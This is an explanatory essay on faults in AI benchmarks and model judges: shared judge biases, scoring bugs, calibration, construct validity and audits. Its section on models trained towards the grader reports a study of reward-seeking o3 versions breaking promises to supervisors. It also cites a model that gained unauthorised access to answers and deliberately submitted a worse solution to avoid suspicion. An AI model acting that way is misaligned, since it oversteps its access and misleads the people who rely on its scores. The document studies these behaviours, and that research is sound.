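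Starting with version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers show how users should treat old results. If the first number changes, the tasks or resources have changed, and users must run the models again. If the second changes, they can keep the models' work but must regrade it. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

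## 2025 and 2026: language models as shared graders

Graders that match text or run tests need an answer that a program can check. Many tasks, like summarising a report or proposing an experiment, have no such answer. People can mark this work, but they are slow and expensive, so benchmark developers often use a model judge instead.

### How a model judge works

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to explain to a patient why antibiotics do not cure a cold. The harness sends the judge a prompt with four parts:

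1. Instructions, such as to mark the answer pass or fail and ignore its style.
2. A rubric, which lists what a good answer contains. Here it might require the points that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics work only against bacteria.
3. The question, with a reference answer if there is one.
4. The model's answer.

The judge usually replies with a short explanation and a verdict, and the harness extracts the verdict and counts it. Other judges give a score from 1 to 5 or choose the better of two answers.

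Laboratories that download a benchmark get its judge prompt along with the questions. If the benchmark also specifies a judge model, they have to use that model to get comparable scores. Developers on public leaderboards also depend on a shared judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) lists Arena-Hard-Auto, AlpacaEval 2.0 and AidanBench as leaderboards that use model judges. A fault in one of these judges can affect every developer's score on that leaderboard.

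### Higher scores for similar models

By 2024, researchers had found that language models tend to favour their own answers. The three leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking on the assumption that this avoids the problem. To test that assumption, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 fields. The judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate they were and how closely their mistakes matched each judge's.

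All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explained part of the correlation, because good models tend to resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

The bias could reverse a ranking. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 67%. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

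*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared mistakes produce this effect. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking other models. When the judge gets a question wrong, the same wrong answer from another model is marked correct and the right answer is marked wrong.

For example, suppose the judge would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and it grades a model that answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15, the model scores 55 + 9 = 64, which is four points too high. Now suppose a better model answers 90 correctly. If it and the judge are both right on 77 and share four wrong answers, it scores only 81. The real 30-point gap between the models shrinks to 17.

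Kim and colleagues found in real leaderboard data that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A laboratory that keeps an old judge so that scores stay comparable may therefore underestimate its newest models.

In both studies the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. A reliable reference answer should reduce the bias, because the judge can then compare two texts instead of deciding what is true. But developers often use model judges because a task has no single correct answer.

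### Agreement beyond accuracy

Kim and colleagues also measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

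Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

These figures probably overstate how much the models share faults of their own. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer also appear to share a mistake. This affects accurate models most, because questions with wrong keys make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

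Counting all the questions on which two models agree would be a worse measure, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. They would choose the same one of the three wrong options on another 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%.

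Suppose the models are in fact both right on 72 questions and give the same wrong answer to nine. Their observed agreement is 81%, and their similarity is

(0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45

The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that barely favours one option is not treated as certain of it. By this measure, leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

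### What a panel of judges adds

An obvious remedy is to take a majority vote of several judges, but this helps less if they make the same mistakes. The table assumes that each judge gives a wrong verdict on 20% of answers. In one case, the judges' errors are independent. In the other, every judge gets the same 10% of answers wrong, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Judges on the panel | Wrong verdicts, independent errors | Wrong verdicts, partly shared errors |
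|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

With partly shared errors, any two judges have a similarity of 0.44, close to the 0.45 in the previous example. Adding judges removes only the errors they do not share, so no panel of this kind can have an error rate below 10%. When an answer misleads all the judges, their wrong verdict is unanimous and so looks especially reliable.

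Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly. In the HELM data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement on wrong answers rising by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A panel of the best models from three companies may therefore be less varied than it appears.

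### Order, length and wording

A model judge's verdict can change even when the quality of the answers does not. Zheng and colleagues, whose 2023 research helped popularise model judges, warned that these judges could favour an answer because of its position or length. AlpacaEval's developers later introduced a correction for length.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides newer evidence on order and wording from a task with no answer key. The benchmark tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about.

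Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% and the worst scored 41%. Guessing would give 50%. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

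When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability that a model gave to one of them changed by up to 25 percentage points. They averaged the results from both orders so that neither position had an advantage. Even after averaging, the models most sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

The contents of the prompt also affected accuracy. Adding the researchers' rubric raised Fable 5's accuracy from 46% to 60%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 46% to 48%. Adding examples of researchers' preferences as well raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy to 54% but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on crude rules in their explanations, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Because the effects of these additions varied by model, a laboratory cannot assume that a prompt developed for one judge will suit another.

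The clearest bias was a focus on how well each proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite the rubric's instruction to avoid this. For pairs written in response to the same question, the models' explanations suggested this focus in 42% of cases, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

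Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the same-question pairs, far below the half expected from guessing. A panel of models with this bias would often agree on the proposal the researchers had rejected.

### Calibration against human marks

Developers can measure a judge's errors and correct for them. They have people mark a sample of answers, then calculate how often the judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. The corrected score is

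(share passed − pass rate for wrong answers) / (pass rate for right answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it passes 71% of a model's answers, the corrected score is (0.71 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 68%. But if the model shares many of the judge's mistakes, the judge might pass 40% of the model's wrong answers. The same 71% would then give a corrected score of only 56%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating every combination of model and judge separately, because a single correction for the judge would leave its bias towards similar models in place.

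People who defend model judges can also point out that human markers disagree. In TASTE, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 49% of the time after it. Agreement reached 68% only among the 65 of 353 comparisons that they judged with strong confidence after discussion. Some disagreements came from different views of which techniques would work, and others from misreading a proposal.

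So it would be unfair to expect a judge to match every human mark. On TASTE, 77% is a more reasonable target than 100%. But when human markers disagree, readers can see that the marks are uncertain, and averaging over more markers reduces the errors they do not share. If every laboratory uses the same judge, they may all get the same wrong verdict, with no disagreement to show that it is uncertain.

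Calibration works well for errors that are common in the sample, such as excessive leniency, a preference for long answers or a tendency to underrate one model. Rare errors are harder to find. If 1% of answers contain a particular fault, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if two turn up, they barely change the judge's measured error rates, so someone has to read the answers to notice a pattern.

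The choice of sample can also hide errors. Developers might keep only answers on which human markers agree, as Baig and colleagues did to get reliable labels. The judge's accuracy on those answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on answers where markers disagree. And if both the judge and the human markers accept a fluent but wrong explanation, the calibration will count the judge's verdict as correct.

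A new model can make an old calibration misleading. Suppose a judge passes answers that cite invented sources, but the calibration sample contained no such answers. The judge's measured error rates would look acceptable. A later model that invented sources in 10% of its answers could then get credit for all of those answers, and the correction would not remove that credit.

Training models to score well with a judge may make such changes more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, without measurements. A laboratory could test it by having people mark a fresh sample of the new model's answers, including some that the judge rated highly.

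## How validation differs between generators and AI evaluation tools

RANDU's history suggests an argument about the evaluation tools that AI laboratories share. It has five premises:

1. Many groups use the same tool.
2. The tool has a fault that the usual checks miss.
3. The fault matters for some uses.
4. The wrong results look plausible.
5. Corrections do not reach results that people have already published.

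If all five are true, laboratories could agree on a wrong score for years. All five were true of RANDU, although the evidence about its effect on published results is indirect because nobody has identified the affected papers.

### How well the premises fit AI tools

Laboratories share questions and answer keys more than they share scoring software, so a wrong answer key affects everyone who uses the benchmark, while a fault in one scoring package affects only that package's users. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three packages (EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect) with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. These differences do not necessarily mean that any package has a bug, because each scores something slightly different. But laboratories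 that all report a BBQ score do not necessarily share the same errors.

The usual checks can miss serious faults. One common check is to reproduce someone else's published score. Before using SWE-Bench Pro for its dashboard, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. The match was good evidence that CAIS ran the benchmark as OpenAI did, but not that the tasks were sound. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

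Scoring errors of a few points are the hardest to notice, as they were with RANDU. Zhao and colleagues found that scoring bugs typically produce no error message. In one case, a bug in EleutherAI's harness gave a small Llama model almost perfect marks on every summarising task in the LongBench benchmark, which a user noticed when comparing the marks with published results. In another, the harness relied on the "unknown" option in BBQ always being in certain positions, and it misclassified over 8,000 answers in a dataset with a different layout. An error like this need not make the score look odd.

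The biggest difference between AI evaluation tools and RANDU is how easily past results can be corrected. A laboratory that has saved a model's replies can rescore them with a corrected grader, whereas most programs that used RANDU are probably lost. But few developers rescore every model, and the old scores remain in earlier announcements and papers.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

Suppose five laboratories test the same model with the same tool. Each result has an independent error of about 2 points because of chance differences between runs, and a fault in the tool lowers every result by 8 points. Independent errors partly cancel in an average. Their typical size falls with the square root of the number of results:

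2/√5 ≈ 0.9

The fault lowers all five results by 8 points, so it lowers their average by 8. With a hundred laboratories, the independent error would shrink to 0.2, but the average would still be 8 points too low.

If the model's true score is 65, the laboratories might report 55, 55, 57, 59 and 59. These results agree well, but a standard 95% confidence interval around their average of 57 would run from about 54.5 to 59.5, well below the true score.

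A fault doesn't change the ranking of models if it lowers every score by the same amount. If two models have true scores of 65 and 61 and each loses about 8 points, they average about 57 and 53. The ranking also stays the same if the fault removes the same proportion of every score. If a fifth of the tasks reject all answers and the rest are typical, the two models score about 52 and 49, so the gap shrinks. The order changes when the fault lowers the better model's score more than the other's and the difference exceeds the true gap. If the better model loses 8 points and the other loses 2, they score 57 and 59.

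Correcting a benchmark's errors sometimes changes how models rank and sometimes changes only their scores. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. A correction in June 2026 raised scores but left rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites a revision of GSM8K that did change the rankings. About 5% of the questions were invalid, and the revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second. Leading models answer nearly all GSM8K questions correctly, so a few bad questions can outweigh the real differences between them.

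A fixed threshold is more vulnerable to a shared fault than a ranking is. Suppose a laboratory must add safeguards if a model scores 60 or more on a test of a dangerous ability. A model with a true score of 65 should trigger them, but a fault in the test makes its results centre on 57. A single laboratory has about a 7% chance of measuring 60 or more by luck. For the average of five laboratories, the chance is about 1 in 2,500, so averaging makes the wrong decision more likely. On a test of safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, the harmful fault would be one that raises scores.

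FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, shows how far faulty problems can move scores relative to a threshold. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems, of which 12 were later corrected and 7 removed, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If the grader had rejected right answers to all 19, a perfect solver would have scored 62%, so a threshold of 70% on the old version might have been out of reach for any model. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached roughly 88% on the corrected tier.

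OpenAI uses evaluation results in deployment decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks. The company warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

Using different tools would reduce the error in the average but make rankings less reliable. The table compares five laboratories that share an 8-point bias to five whose tools have independent biases of about that size.

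| | Typical error in the five-laboratory average | Typical error in the gap between two laboratories' models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same tool | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Different tools | 3.7 | 11.7 |

A shared harness is therefore a sensible choice for a leaderboard but a poor one for testing whether a model meets a safety threshold, where using a second tool with different faults is worth the loss of comparability.

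### A precise target and a loosely defined one

A random number generator is meant to imitate independent random numbers, which have exact mathematical properties. For example, triples of successive outputs, plotted as points, should fill a cube evenly, and anyone can calculate how far RANDU falls short of this. A benchmark score, however, is meant to measure an ability such as reasoning, which has no agreed mathematical definition.

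*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes construct validity, a term psychologists use, as the degree to which a test score provides evidence for claims about the quality the test should measure. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems and counts an answer as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer. A perfect harness would show how many of these problems a model solved, but not whether the model could reason about other problems.

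Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness", for instance, has many possible meanings). About 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely agreed definition. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

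The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because calculators aren't allowed. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers.

Researchers can look for indirect evidence of construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), benchmarks for the same ability should agree, and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others. The second requirement is hard to meet. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each with two agent set-ups. A single common factor explained most of the variation in scores. They selected 12 benchmarks, and each of the others had a rank correlation of at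 least 0.7 with one of the 12.

Agreement between two mathematics benchmarks is weak evidence that either measures mathematics in particular, because a coding benchmark might rank the models in much the same way. The similar rankings could reflect a real general ability, but similar training or similar faults in the benchmarks could also contribute.

Validation can show conclusively whether a generator is suitable for a specific use, such as simulations that take three numbers at a time. Validating a benchmark requires checking the scoring and then making a separate case that the score measures what the benchmark's name suggests, because no audit of code or answer keys can settle that question.

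### One formula and thousands of separate marks

Two constants, 65,539 and 2³¹, are enough to prove RANDU's defect for every seed and every triple. No such formula covers a whole benchmark, because each task has its own wording, answer key and perhaps tests. Proving that one task is sound doesn't show whether the next one is. Wang and colleagues' AI agent had to examine 34,285 tasks one at a time to audit 168 benchmarks.

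A single faulty task does limited damage. One wrong answer key in a benchmark of 500 questions changes a score by at most 0.2 percentage points. A fault in the code that extracts answers is more like RANDU's defect, because it can affect every question.

People can also spot wrong marks individually, and one reply was enough to expose a scoring fault in DROP. RANDU's defect could not be found this way because no single output is wrong. If 5% of marks are wrong, someone who reads 100 chosen at random has a better than 99% chance of encountering at least one error.

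To validate an AI evaluation tool, outsiders need its records. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format and a shared repository for evaluation results, including scores for individual questions. The paper also compares official HELM records with its own reruns. On one reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, a family of open models, contained empty replies that had scored zero, while the reruns produced actual replies with low scores. On another test, the two runs had used different questions even though they followed the same recipe. An average score would have hidden both problems. The cause was not always clear from the records, because some lacked details of how the model had been run.

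Public code and logs help only if someone examines them. IBM printed RANDU's code in its manual, where every user could see the multiplier, but few knew what to calculate from it. Reading an AI evaluation transcript takes much less mathematics, though judging an answer in medicine or advanced physics requires an expert.

### Models trained towards the grader

Nobody built simulations to exploit RANDU's planes. AI developers, however, often train models with automatic graders, and training can favour answers that exploit a grader's faults. A model may then learn to aim at whatever the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking.

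Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

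They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. The copies then faced coding tasks in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. They broke the promise at these rates:

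| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Most of it comes from the fall to 9% when the grader rewarded honesty, since the 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents. Højmark and colleagues also studied an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

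These experiments used artificial beliefs and, for o3, versions without safety training, so they do not show how much any published benchmark score is inflated. They do show that training can make a model more responsive to its grader, which RANDU's users never had to consider. The bias that Borgwaldt and Brandl measured at Karlsruhe would be the same if someone ran their program today. A grader's fault, however, can become more harmful with each new model, as with the judge that passed invented sources. The bias then differs between models, so rankings are no longer reliable either.

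Unusual scores may also become a less reliable warning. A user noticed the LongBench bug because the scores were too good, but a model could deliberately avoid such scores. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

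### Laboratories' interest in their scores

Physicists gained nothing from RANDU's errors, but an AI laboratory can gain customers and investment from a high score. It therefore has more reason to investigate a result that looks too low than one that looks too high, which can bias its scores even if its checks are honest. Suppose half of a laboratory's benchmarks have faults that add 3 points and half have faults that subtract 3, so the errors average zero. If the laboratory fixes only the faults that lowered its scores, its average will be 1.5 points too high.

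Outsiders often cannot tell whether this has happened. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's test the following April gave about 10%. OpenAI had used a prerelease version of the model, and the problem set had changed, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI's claim was false. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

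Laboratories sometimes publish findings against their own interest, as OpenAI and Cursor did when they reported leaked solutions. But a laboratory chooses which checks to publish, so these examples do not show how often it investigates its high scores.

### What the available checks can catch

A reference solution works like Park and Miller's check value for a generator. It is known to be correct, so if it fails the task's own tests, the tests or the set-up must be wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying a program that solves each task automatically for this check. Published evidence that the check works is modest. Terminal-Bench's maintainers proposed repairs to 22 tasks in version 2.0, and Wang and colleagues class four of the repairs as simple fixes to resources or reference solutions. The check cannot reveal tests that are too strict, because the reference solution meets even the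 requirements that the task never mentions. In CRustBench, for example, agents must translate programs into the language Rust. The grader requires one hand-written interface, so it rejects correct translations that use another.

An agent that does nothing can reveal graders that give credit for no work. One such agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. Because it submits nothing, it cannot reveal a grader that accepts bad work, so testers also need an agent that actively looks for shortcuts. KernelBench, for instance, left the correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. An idle agent would have missed this flaw because it would have scored zero, as it should on a sound benchmark.

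A second, independently written harness can catch bugs in the first. Such comparisons exposed the error in Hugging Face's scoring function for image tests. Shi and colleagues applied this idea to more than 80 benchmarks, which they adapted to a common framework called Harbor. They ran the same agents and models on the original and adapted versions and compared average scores. Both versions use the same answer keys, so the comparison cannot find errors in the keys. It also misses any mistake that the second programmer copies from the first. Rewriting a harness can also introduce bugs. Every adaptation went through three stages of review, yet the one for GAIA2 never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for. All four GAIA2 tasks that reached a later human review timed out whatever the agent did.

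Statistical searches look for questions with a strange pattern of results. Truong and colleagues assume that a benchmark's average score measures a single ability, so models that do well overall should be more likely to pass any given question. Suppose a question has the wrong answer in its key, and 38 of 40 strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong. Among 40 weak models, ten happen to choose the answer in the key and pass. The weak models did better than the strong ones, so the search flags the question for an expert to review.

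Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of real flaws, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had them. One GSM8K question asked for a price in dollars, and the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

No single statistic found all the invalid GSM8K questions. The method also needs results from many different models, because similar models can fail the same questions and so hide a fault. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Even then, the method cannot detect a fault in a question that every model fails, because there is no pattern to analyse. It also misses faults that strong models exploit better than weak ones, since the results match those expected from a sound question.

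Private test sets protect against leaks, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Models found SWE-bench solutions in public project histories, which unpublished problems don't have. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the problems. Epoch AI has made only 12 FrontierMath problems public, so most outsiders had no chance to find the errors in the rest. The benchmark appeared in November 2024, and in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

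Versioned scores limit the damage from a fault after it is discovered, but they do not help to discover it. In its June 2026 changelog, Epoch AI reported how many problems it had corrected and removed. It kept the old version available and recalculated scores for a selection of notable models. Readers can therefore tell which version a new score refers to, although scores in old announcements have no version label.

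Outside auditors have less reason to protect a laboratory's scores. FutureHouse found the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Their influence depends on whether maintainers and users listen. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* appeared. One contributor to the discussion had audited the whole set, judged between 15% and 24% of its tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers, but got no reply.

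### How much the audits are finding

Scrutiny of AI benchmarks now seems to work quickly. Most of the benchmark faults with known dates became public within 18 months, and Epoch AI released its corrected problems a month after announcing its review. Reviewers can also use AI models to find faults, and RANDU's users had nothing comparable. OpenAI says flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago, because models can inspect prompts, tests and transcripts in great detail. Wang and colleagues' agent independently found 14 of 21 faults that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had repaired. The tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* matched 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified in a set of 50 biology tasks.

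But times to discovery cover only faults that someone has found. A fault from 2024 that is still hidden is missing from the figures, so they make detection look faster than it is. The agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench is also based only on known faults. The agent missed a third of the faults that the maintainers had noticed, and it may miss a larger share of those they overlooked.

Auditors also tend to start with failures. Shi and colleagues selected tasks that three leading models passed in no more than a third of attempts, and human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Tasks that wrongly accept bad work look easy, so this method leaves them out, as did OpenAI's choice of tasks that o3 often failed. Consistent with this, removing the tasks that Wang and colleagues flagged raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench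 2.0. Scores could also rise because overly strict tests are common, so the increase does not prove that auditors missed lenient ones.

Safety benchmarks deserve particular caution. Wang and colleagues' agent flagged major problems in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, compared with 13.2% of mathematics tasks. About half of the problems in the safety group concerned grading, including unreliable model judges. The audit also left out benchmarks with inherently subjective grading, which are the hardest to check. If the auditing model shares a judge's mistakes, it may approve the judge's wrong verdicts.

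The optimistic case is therefore strongest for wrong answer keys and overly strict tests in popular coding and mathematics benchmarks. It is weaker for lenient grading, judges with common biases, and doubts about what a score means. These problems matter most when a laboratory uses a threshold to decide whether a model is safe.

Auditors could measure what they miss by planting known faults, such as lenient tests and misleading rubrics, in a sound benchmark and counting how many the audit finds. Fishman and Moore similarly used RANDU to check their tests.
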